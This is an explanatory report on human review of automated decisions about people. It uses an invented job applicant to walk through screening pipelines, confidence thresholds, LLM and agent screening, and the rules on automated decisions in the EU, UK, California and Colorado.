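# Human review of low-confidence and sensitive AI decisions about people

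## How an automated workflow reaches a decision about a person

An automated workflow is a chain of steps in which software takes in a case, scores it and triggers an action. Employers run such workflows on job applications, insurers on claims, hospitals on scans, and banks and security teams on payments and logins that look suspicious. In some workflows, the software only makes a suggestion, which has no effect on the person until a human adopts it. In others, the software itself sends the rejection, blocks the account or cuts the computer off from the network. Human review means that a person judges the case somewhere along the chain. Its defenders argue that a reviewer may prevent errors, and that an organisation may owe people a human decision-maker however accurate the machine is.

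Software can take over only part of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different extent, so two organisations that buy the same software may leave very different amounts of judgement to their staff.

### One application, step by step

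Hiring is a useful example because regulators have examined it closely. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical sequence in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Software searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications and scores it. An applicant who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter sees the application.

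Marta, an invented applicant, wants a place on a retailer's trainee scheme for stock planners. The scheme has 100 places and 10,000 applicants, the figures the ICO gives for an early-careers scheme in its *Key findings*. At intake, Marta fills in a web form and uploads her CV. She must answer yes or no to whether she has the right to work in the UK, and a "no" would end her application. The trade name for such questions is "kill questions". The ICO does not count their results as decisions because the software applies a fixed rule and weighs nothing about the applicant.

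The software then turns the CV into facts it can compare, such as qualifications, job titles and years of experience. Marta spent two years in a hospital's stores, where she forecast demand for dressings and ordered them, but her job title was "stores assistant". The software records two years of warehouse work and no planning experience, and every later step uses that incorrect record. Extraction also fails when documents are hard to read. *Announcing Amazon Augmented AI* (Amazon Web Services, 2019) gives low-quality scans and poor handwriting on mortgage forms as reasons for a human check.

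The software then combines Marta's traits into a suitability score, using weights the recruiter has set for the role, and gives her 41 out of 100. Such scores can be unstable. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms and reported in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently from one attempt to the next.

The software also attaches a confidence score to its output, here 94%, to express how likely that output is to be right. The suitability score rates Marta, while the confidence score rates what the software has concluded about her. Each has its own cut-off. The pass mark for suitability is 60, so at 41 the output is "reject". The threshold for confidence is 90%: above it the workflow acts alone, and below it a recruiter gets the file. At 94% the workflow acts alone. Confidence is high because an applicant with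 no planning experience falls far short of the pass mark, and the calculation takes the missing experience as fact. (Whether outputs marked 94% really turn out right 94% of the time is a question of calibration.)

That evening Marta receives a rejection by email and the workflow closes her file. Finally, it writes a record, which should include the extracted facts, both scores, the cut-offs in force, the software version and the time, because nobody could later find the two lost years from the final score alone.

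### Four places for a person

A recruiter could get involved before the rejection goes out, while the workflow is running, afterwards by checking a sample of decisions, or when the candidate appeals.

If no rejection can leave the company until a recruiter approves it, the recruiter is what Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a "gate", because the process yields no decision without the human contribution. If the emails go out by default and a recruiter can stop them from a dashboard, the recruiter is a "switch". When no recruiter is at the desk, Marta gets the rejection if there is only a switch, but a gate keeps her waiting for a decision.

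A switch can work on one file or on the whole system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers both in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Under the checklist, operators should have easy-to-reach override buttons and "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt everything when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Baum and Laux also class a delayed correction with live control if it can come before the decision takes effect, as when the retailer holds its rejections until Friday and a recruiter can withdraw any of them before release.

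Auditing a sample of past decisions corrects the process rather than the individual decision, as Baum and Laux point out. The EDPS suggests auditing a defined share of the logs, for instance 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. At that rate, Marta's file has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching an auditor. If it does, the auditor may get the extraction step repaired for next year's applicants, but Marta stays rejected unless the retailer chooses to reopen her case.

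An appeal does concern the individual decision. The ICO explains that under UK law, people can contest a decision made about them without a real person involved, give their own account and ask for a human to look again. Marta can explain that her stores job was a planning job, which wasn't clear from her CV. But an appeal comes after the harm, when the 100 places may already be filled, and it helps only people who know they have something to appeal against.

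People also shape the workflow before it starts, when they choose the weights and the pass mark. Baum and Laux treat this as a form of control in its own right, provided that someone keeps revising the settings based on the results. However, it does not involve reviewing individual cases. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says that designing or configuring a model is not enough, because that work happens long before any real decision and cannot change a specific outcome.

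### Two kinds of error

A classifier that screens for suitable applicants can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom the workflow advances, and a false negative is a suitable one whom it rejects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 of the retailer's 10,000 applicants could do the job well.

| | Workflow advances | Workflow rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 suitable applicants | 1,600 | 400 (false negatives) |
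| 8,000 unsuitable applicants | 400 (false positives) | 7,600 |

The table has 400 errors of each kind, and they affect different people. When an unsuitable applicant gets through, the retailer wastes an interview, and the interviewer will probably notice the error. Marta is one of the 400 suitable applicants who were rejected. She bears most of the harm, and although the retailer loses a good planner, it receives no sign that anything went wrong. Raising the pass mark reduces wasted interviews but rejects more suitable applicants, and lowering it does the reverse.

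Reviewers can catch errors only in the decisions they read. Staff who study only the 2,000 shortlisted applicants can remove every false positive but will find no false negatives. The ICO describes a manager who sees each candidate's score as red, amber or green, prioritises the greens, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on what the software is looking for. A bank's fraud detector looks for fraud, so blocking an honest customer's card is a false positive. In this case, the false positive is the error that harms the individual.

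### Silent decisions

A silent decision is an automated action that affects a person without a human judging the case or anyone telling the person that no human did. The retailer emailed Marta the outcome of her application, which no human had judged. If the email left out how the retailer decided, she will probably assume that a recruiter read her CV and preferred somebody else, so she will have no reason to ask for a human to review it.

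Employers can fail to tell candidates about automated decisions without meaning to. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most thought their tools only supported their managers' decisions. Candidates could usually tell that a tool was in use because they had to take its tests, but privacy notices often gave only general information or pointed to a third party's policy. The employers had volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not measure how common the practice is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

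A decision can still count as solely automated when a person clicks the final button. The ICO classifies the "red" rejections in its example this way because the manager who pressed the button merely rubber-stamped the score.

In other cases the applicant may not know that a score exists. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold AI, which sells candidate-ranking tools to large employers, gathers information about unsuspecting applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the plaintiffs complain that applicants get no opportunity to correct inaccuracies. If these allegations are true, an applicant with Marta's problem could miss out on one job after another because of the same faulty entry.

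### Two triggers for review

An organisation that automates only some decisions needs a rule for choosing which cases a person reviews. One common rule is to send a case to a person when the confidence score falls below the threshold. *Amazon Augmented AI features* describes a commercial service from AWS that lets customers set the threshold and adjust it to balance accuracy against cost. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it (*Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*). The EDPS warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may detect high uncertainty and continue anyway if its designers gave it no way to pass the case to a human.

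The other trigger for human review is the decision's subject matter. Decisions in a sensitive category go to a person whatever the model's confidence score. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds the AI company's customers, requires a qualified person to review any recommendation to screen, rank or reject job candidates before anyone acts on it.

A decision can set off one trigger without the other. Marta's rejection is a sensitive decision with a confidence score of 94%, so a rule based only on confidence sends it through without human review. Another applicant, Jonas, wrote his preferred interview time on a paper form. The scan could be read as 10 or 16, and the software reports 55% confidence. The same rule sends his form to a human, even though the answer matters little and a clerk can settle it with a phone call. Some cases set off both triggers. The EDPS mentions a claim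 for welfare benefits in which income records conflict with the income that the claimant declared. The evidence is unclear, and the claimant's livelihood may depend on the benefits.

### Language models and agents

Marta's workflow is of an older type, with fixed fields and a pass mark. Language models, which take in and produce ordinary prose, changed the extraction and scoring steps. They can connect "forecast demand for dressings" with planning experience where a keyword search would find nothing. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested how well such models choose between candidates. They started from 186 real job advertisements, generated CVs that met the stated requirements, and then added or removed qualifications so that one CV in each pair was better. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better CV in 96% of pairs,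 compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger and newer models generally did better than small ones. But when two CVs were equally good and the models could choose neither, they did not reliably do so. This is a problem for the low-confidence trigger, which works only if the software detects that it has no good basis for a choice.

An agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out several actions in a row, changes the workflow itself. In recruitment, Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) describes a tool that takes a recruiter's brief, suggests a shortlist, and may also prepare messages to candidates and organise the next step. Suppose the retailer gives such an agent access to a database of CVs. The agent searches for "stock planner", reads the first 200 results and writes to 40 people. Because of the search term it chose,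 Marta's CV never comes up. Nobody has scored or rejected her, and a recruiter who carefully checks and approves all 40 messages will not see her name.

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers of earlier systems checked a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, whereas overseers of agents must follow a stream of intermediate actions that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The rules have begun to shift towards actions too. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred customers from automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The version in force since 20 November 2026 (OpenAI, *Usage policies*, 2026) refers instead to high-stakes "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or interests.

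There is no single moment of decision to guard, so designers have to choose points at which the agent stops. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes checkpoints that designers specify in advance and reviews that the coordinating software requests during a run, for example when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. The paper adds that people review less well when they receive too many requests, particularly under time pressure. Reviewers at a checkpoint before the 40 messages go out would still miss Marta. Onrec advises employers to examine a sample of the candidates whom the system did not select. For an agent, that sample has to come from the whole database, since most of the people it passed over never appeared on any list.

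## When a suggestion counts as a decision

Most laws on automated decisions impose duties on organisations that let software decide, and few or none on organisations whose staff treat its output as one source of advice. Employers therefore have a reason to call their software advisory. They may also sincerely believe that it is, as most of the employers the ICO interviewed did.

In most cases, whether the software or a person made the decision depends on what happens if staff do nothing and what they consider before acting. If a rejection goes out without anyone acting, the software has decided. The software has also decided if a recruiter presses "reject" just because the screen shows Marta's score of 41. If the recruiter opens her CV, reads that she forecast demand for dressings and still turns her down, the recruiter has made the decision, with the score as one piece of evidence.

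### Five hard cases

Suppose a retailer's software ranks 200 applicants. A recruiter reads files from the top and stops at number 20, when she has enough good candidates. The ranking was a suggestion about reading order for those 20 people, but it was a decision against the other 180, whose files she never read, although the retailer never set a pass mark and the recruiter never rejected anyone.

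A recruiter who uses a filter never sees the applicants it removes. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives the example of an employer that uses software to select 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Even if managers question the 10 carefully, nobody has considered the other 77.

At another employer in the same draft, software does not recommend a developer for a management post, and two people then review the output. Suppose the form reaches them with "not eligible" already ticked, and changing the tick requires a written reason while confirming it takes one click. Formally, nothing happens to the developer until they confirm. But if they click without opening her evaluations, the software has made the decision. The file would show the same tick and two names if they had read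 the evaluations first.

A temporary suspension takes effect before anyone reviews it. For example, a delivery platform's software flags a courier's account for suspected fraud and locks it on Friday evening, and an employee examines the case on Monday. The employee decides whether to close the account for good, but the software alone decided that the courier would earn nothing over the weekend. Reopening the account does not restore the lost pay.

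When one firm calculates a score and another acts on it, both may deny having let a computer decide. For example, if a bank refuses a loan because of a credit agency's score, the agency can say that it only supplies information, and the bank can say that one of its employees signed the refusal.

### "Solely automated" in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. So Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, no human took a real part in it and its effect is serious. Even then, an organisation may make the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

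In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a reading of "solely" under which one click by an employee would have been enough to avoid the rule. In their view, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a score that one firm had given to another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

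The judges disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw a gap in SCHUFA's reading of the law, under which only the bank made a decision. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

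Oddly, whether SCHUFA makes decisions depends on how its customers behave. If one bank follows the score automatically and another treats it as one item in a full file, SCHUFA makes a decision about the first bank's applicants but only informs the second bank. The court gave no figure for how strong the reliance has to be. It also did not settle whether an employer's own score becomes a decision when the employer's staff follow it closely. The judges' broad reading of "decision" supports treating such a score as one, but the gap they wanted to close arose because two companies were involved.

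### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal traits. The Act also relaxed the restrictions, so organisations may now make most solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, such as human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health records.

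The words "in the taking of the decision" mean that human involvement counts only if it occurs in the individual case. This fits the ICO's position that configuring a model is not enough, and its treatment of the manager who glanced at the red scores before rejecting the candidates. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts because the judgment came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account. A British credit agency is therefore less certain of its legal position than a German one.

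### "Substantially replace" in California

California's new regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand what the output means and how to use it, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make a different decision based on what they find.

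Under this definition, an employer's software falls outside the regulations if a recruiter has the training, studies the whole file and has the power to disagree, even if the recruiter agrees with every score. Many smaller companies also fall outside the regulations. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the regulations apply only to businesses that have about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado does not exclude smaller companies in this way.

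### "Materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending and education. To meet that standard, the software's output must be more than a negligible ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or limiting the options.

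In the EU, the UK and California, the rules do not cover the software if a person exercises enough judgement. In Colorado, the test is how much the software contributed, even if a person also considered the case carefully. The results differ most when a score and a manager's careful judgement both shaped the outcome, which is how many employers would describe their hiring.

The statute exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. That exemption is hard to apply to language models because their summaries can contain judgements. If a program condenses each of 87 CVs into one sentence and describes an applicant as "rather junior", a recruiter may read no further. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) includes any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the software generates among the inferences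 that can influence a decision. Under that definition, an employer would struggle to argue that the program only summarised.

#### The presumption and the two August standards

A rejected applicant can rarely prove that a score changed a recruiter's mind, because the employer has the files and the witnesses. The statute lets the Attorney General set presumptions to deal with this. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed to presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual and matched the outcome, and if either the decision-maker had reviewed it or the employer had used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips thought this description fitted most products that screen applicants, rank CVs or score structured interviews.

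An employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the output was a negligible factor, and the department invited comments on two definitions of "negligible". Under Standard 1, a factor was negligible only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, not merely because other factors mattered more. Relevant evidence included a judgement the decision-maker recorded before seeing the score, a decision that went against the score, or a documented and consistently applied cut-off such as a minimum grade average.

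Under Standard 2, any factor that was not substantial could count as negligible. An output might count as negligible if independent factors had played a significantly larger role. The employer could show that the decision-maker had analysed substantial other information, reached an outcome consistent with it, and had the authority and subject knowledge to decide.

Suppose an employer bases a fifth of a hiring decision on an AI score and the rest on interviews and work samples. Under Standard 1, the Act would probably cover the tool, because a fifth is not a trifling share. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews and samples played the significantly larger role, since together they carry four times the weight. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog on data privacy, concluded that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to place their technology outside the Act.

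#### The text adopted in November

The department chose Standard 2 for its October draft, and the Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Colorado now presumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters.

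The evidence against the presumption largely follows Standard 2. It includes whether the person who decided independently analyzed substantial other information and had the authority and expertise to do so. It also includes whether that person "had the time reasonably necessary", which was in neither of the August standards. A recruiter who handled 60 files in an hour would have difficulty meeting this requirement. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence, as it did under Standard 1.

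Staney describes a hiring example from the adopted rules in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other evidence.

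The presumption determines only whether the Act covers the tool. An employer that fails to rebut it must give the applicant the notices and the opportunity for review that the Act requires for covered tools. Failing to rebut it does not mean that the employer discriminated against anyone or made a bad decision.

### Objections to the Colorado rules

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) objected to the statute's low threshold and asked the department to tighten it. It pointed out that the "non-de minimis factor" test is much easier to meet than California's, which requires a tool to replace human decision-making. Companies that operate in both states do face two tests for one product. But the legislature wrote "non-de minimis" into the Act and allowed the Attorney General to clarify how it applies, so a rule that covered only tools that replace human decision-making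 would conflict with the statute. Standard 2 partly meets CCIA's request.

The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed Standard 2 but attacked the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that treating agreement between the output and the outcome as a sign of influence, as the October draft still did, confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. In the Chamber's view, this penalised accurate tools and weakened the incentive to have humans review their output.

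Agreement alone is indeed weak evidence that the score influenced the reviewer. If the software and a reviewer work separately, each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right, and make unrelated errors, they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time without any influence. But this does not justify putting the burden of proof on the applicant, who cannot see what the reviewer read. The reviewer in the Chamber's example can also rebut the presumption if the employer kept a record of the work. The presumption does burden employers with record-keeping, especially those that handle many applications quickly.

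The Chamber's complaint may be out of date now that the text has been adopted. Staney writes that the presumption applies once the employer has reviewed the output, and doesn't mention agreement with the outcome as a condition. If that condition has been dropped, the presumption also covers an employer whose recruiter overrules a score, and the employer has to point to the disagreement to rebut it.

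Crenshaw also asked the department to exclude tools that apply criteria set by people in advance, such as eligibility checks with a fixed cut-off, arguing that they involve no discretion. The ICO takes a similar view of kill questions. The Colorado Department of Law took the opposite view in one of its August examples, in which software finds that a home buyer's income exceeds a programme's limit of $75,000 and an employee reviews the result. The organisation must still tell the applicant that it used an automated system. The Chamber is right that nobody needs to reconsider such a rule in each case, but software can apply a simple rule to a wrong figure, and an applicant who does not know about the calculation cannot correct that figure.

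The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay jointly urged stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel testified at the hearing on 26 October. The choice of standard matters a great deal to applicants. Under Standard 2, an employer can let a score decide a close case and still argue that interviews played a significantly larger role overall. An applicant rejected because of the score would then have no right under the Act to learn that it existed.

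### Where Colorado's law stands

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. It replaces a 2024 law that the state never put into practice. The adopted rules were still not final on 3 December, according to Staney. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. Until 2030, a company generally has 60 days to correct a violation before the Attorney General can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

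Enforcement is on hold. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Staney writes that a court order in that case bars the state from enforcing the new Act until two weeks after the judge rules. The order does not change the Act's effective date, so an employer that waits for the ruling could have only two weeks' notice.

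Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other industries complained at the October hearing about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. The department answered that the Attorney General would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this statement was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first duties taking effect.

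### The five cases under the four tests

The table shows whether the software's output would probably trigger each law's rules. It assumes the organisation is large enough for California's regulations to apply.

| Case | GDPR Article 22 | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, 180 of 200 files unread | Yes, for the 180 | Yes, for the 180 | Yes, for the 180 | Yes for the 180; presumed for the 20 |
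| Filter that removes 77 of 87 applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-ticked "not eligible" | Only if reviewers just click | Only if reviewers just click | Only if reviewers just click | Presumed, until the employer proves a real review |
| Courier's account locked for a weekend | Depends on how serious the effect is | Depends on how serious the effect is | Yes | Probably not |
| Agency's score that a bank follows | Yes, and the agency itself decides | Yes for the bank; unsettled for the agency | Yes, for the bank | Yes, for the bank |

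The filter is the easiest of the five cases because no human considered the 77 applicants. Colorado's statute covers it without the presumption, because it lists constraining the options as a way of affecting an outcome. The recruiter with the ranked list has a slightly better argument because she saw all 200 names. But she saw only a name and a rank for most of them, and California's definition requires her to analyse the output along with other relevant information, which she did for only 20 people.

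Colorado treats the pre-ticked form differently from the other jurisdictions. Suppose both reviewers read six years of evaluations, discuss the developer's technical test and then leave the tick in place. In the EU, the UK and California, a human has made the decision, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply. In Colorado, the Act applies by default, and the employer has to show what the reviewers did. In its August example, the Colorado Department of Law required the employer to tell the developer about the automated system even though two people had reviewed its output.

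No human took part in locking the courier's account, so the dispute is about whether the effect was significant. The 2018 EU guidelines give a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of a significant effect, which favours the platform, but they also mention effects on a person's circumstances, and two days without income can be serious for someone who lives from week to week. California's regulations list suspension among the work-related decisions they cover, for contractors as well as employees. Colorado's Act covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A self-employed courier flagged by the software for suspected fraud probably falls outside the Act on both grounds.

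These exemptions remove large areas from Colorado's test, regardless of how much the software influenced the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded cybersecurity activities, medical devices under federal oversight, and most non-employment decisions by hospitals and health insurers.

The laws assign responsibility differently when one firm uses a score that another firm calculated. The SCHUFA ruling places a duty on the agency that calculates the score, because that agency is the one that can explain it. California and Colorado start with the business that uses the score. The Colorado Department of Law recognised in August that this may not always work, and asked who should carry the duties when a staffing agency runs the software, deals with the applicants and passes the results to an employer. Its draft defined deploying a tool as using it in a way that materially influences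 a decision, which suggests that the employer would carry them. If a bank in Germany turns down an applicant, the applicant can ask the credit agency to explain the score, but in Colorado the applicant would have to start with the bank.

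## The case for human review, premise by premise

These laws give employers a reason to use reviewers, but they do not show that reviewers are worth having. Defenders of human review make two main arguments.

The error argument has four premises:

1. The automated system makes errors that harm people.
2. The organisation can tell in advance, from the confidence score or the type of decision, which cases need checking.
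3. A reviewer who reads those cases corrects more errors than they add.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of the review, including the delay.

The entitlement argument is about what an organisation owes people when it denies them something important:

1. It owes them a person who answers for the decision.
2. It owes them a hearing from someone who can take in a circumstance that nobody foresaw.
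3. It owes them a decision-maker who can show mercy.
4. It owes them these things even if the decisions become no more accurate.

If software became so accurate that human reviewers could not reduce its errors, the error argument would no longer justify human review, but the entitlement argument still would.

### The error argument

Automated systems make harmful errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of MIDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for benefit fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and charged people with fraud. If they did not answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong.

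But people make errors too. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts, such as which prisoners would break parole, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in almost every study he found. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%.

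One reason is that experts are inconsistent. Two people facing the same decision often reach different conclusions, as Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* points out. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which juvenile court judges gave longer sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) cites research on domestic violence cases in which about 20% of the defendants whom judges released offended again. The researchers estimated that machine forecasts could have halved that share.

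Newer systems do well on some tasks that used to need an expert. In the CV test by Castleman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always chose the better candidate. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, though this result supports combining radiologists with AI, not using AI alone.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that human flaws do not show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The studies of formulas also mostly concerned forecasts that somebody could later check, such as whether a prisoner reoffended. They do not show whether people or formulas are better at judging what Marta learned in a hospital's stores. In any case, the error argument requires only that reviewers improve the decisions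 they receive, not that they be better than the software overall.

The organisation therefore has to choose the right cases to review. Confidence scores help if wrong outputs tend to get lower scores, but they would not have flagged Marta's rejection, which was wrong despite a confidence score of 94%. The type of decision is usually a poor guide to where the errors are, but it does show where an error would do the most harm.

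A confidence score can be useful even if some errors get high scores. In an invented example, software makes 10,000 decisions. Of the 1,000 with low confidence, 30% are wrong, compared with 3% of the other 9,000. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions they read but also overturns 10% of the correct ones.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong before review | 300 | 270 |
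| Errors the reviewer corrects | 180 | 162 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 70 | 873 |
| Wrong after review | 190 | 981 |

Total errors fall from 570 to 460 if the reviewer reads only the low-confidence cases. They rise to 1,171 if the reviewer reads every case, because the reviewer then sees many more correct decisions and changes some of them to wrong ones.

There is much dispute about whether reviewers in practice correct more errors than they add. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made statistical estimates of the risk of reoffending less accurate by overriding them. Meehl had described a case in which an override is obviously right: a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The probation officers apparently thought they had similarly strong reasons to override the estimates when they did not.

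Huq also points to sentencing in US federal courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory, which freed judges to depart from what was in effect a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This evidence is weaker because there is no agreed correct sentence to count errors against. Huq accepts that disparities alone do not prove an arrangement is flawed.

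Michigan's experience supports human review. When a person checked the fraud findings, 44% were wrong, compared with 93% when nobody did. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the process still performed poorly with review, accusing almost as many innocent people as guilty ones. Reviewers can improve on bad software more easily than on good software, because there are more errors to correct and fewer correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

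Huq also rejects a narrower form of review, in which people can appeal to a human only if they lost by a small margin. Reviewers would still reverse some correct refusals, and the people who appeal might be those with money and education rather than those with a good case. The organisation could avoid that bias by sending every borderline refusal to a reviewer without waiting for an appeal, but it would still need reviewers who can tell whether a person's account is true.

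The benefits of review also have to outweigh its drawbacks, including delay. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), from an Australian public law blog, discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, with a human referee checking each draft. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A slow and careful referee also does some harm to a claimant who cannot pay the rent until the ruling arrives.

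Huq argues that organisations would often do more good by testing and repairing the whole system than by reviewing single cases. But a single case can reveal what needs repair. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, describes Colorado's benefits software, which apparently applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A hearing at which experts examine the code may cost far more than one patient's benefits, but that cost may be small if the hearing exposes a fault that affects thousands of others. Citron wants courts to count those future cases when they decide how much process a person should get. The benefit depends on someone correcting the code after the hearing.

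### The entitlement argument

Suppose the retailer's software makes fewer errors than its recruiters. Marta may still want someone at the company to give reasons for her rejection and accept the blame if it was wrong.

Huq replies that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. He adds that officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. An organisation can also accept liability without using a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues mention IDx-DR, which has malpractice insurance because it makes diagnoses without a doctor.

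However, a designer's reasons concern applicants in general. They explain why the software gives weight to planning experience, but not why it found none in Marta's CV. Someone has to look at her file to answer that.

The person who answers for a decision may also not really have made it. Under the Nevada plan, a referee who agrees with the draft signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. With five minutes per case, referees may sign reasons they have never thought through. Crootof and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. If Marta is owed someone who answers for her rejection, that person should have been able to decide otherwise.

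#### Unforeseen circumstances

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends "individual justice", the idea that each case should be judged on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can provide this. Machine learning researchers use the similar term "individual fairness" to mean treating similar people similarly, but in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the two ideas contradict each other. If the retailer's software gives every stores assistant the same low score, it treats people with similar records similarly, but it is still unjust to Marta, whose job was different.

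Citron starts from the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because it settles the outcome once the facts are known, while "drive reasonably" is a standard because somebody has to judge what it requires. Citron favours automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human bias is a greater risk than automation bias. She would have people apply any policy that lets someone plead extenuating circumstances software cannot anticipate.

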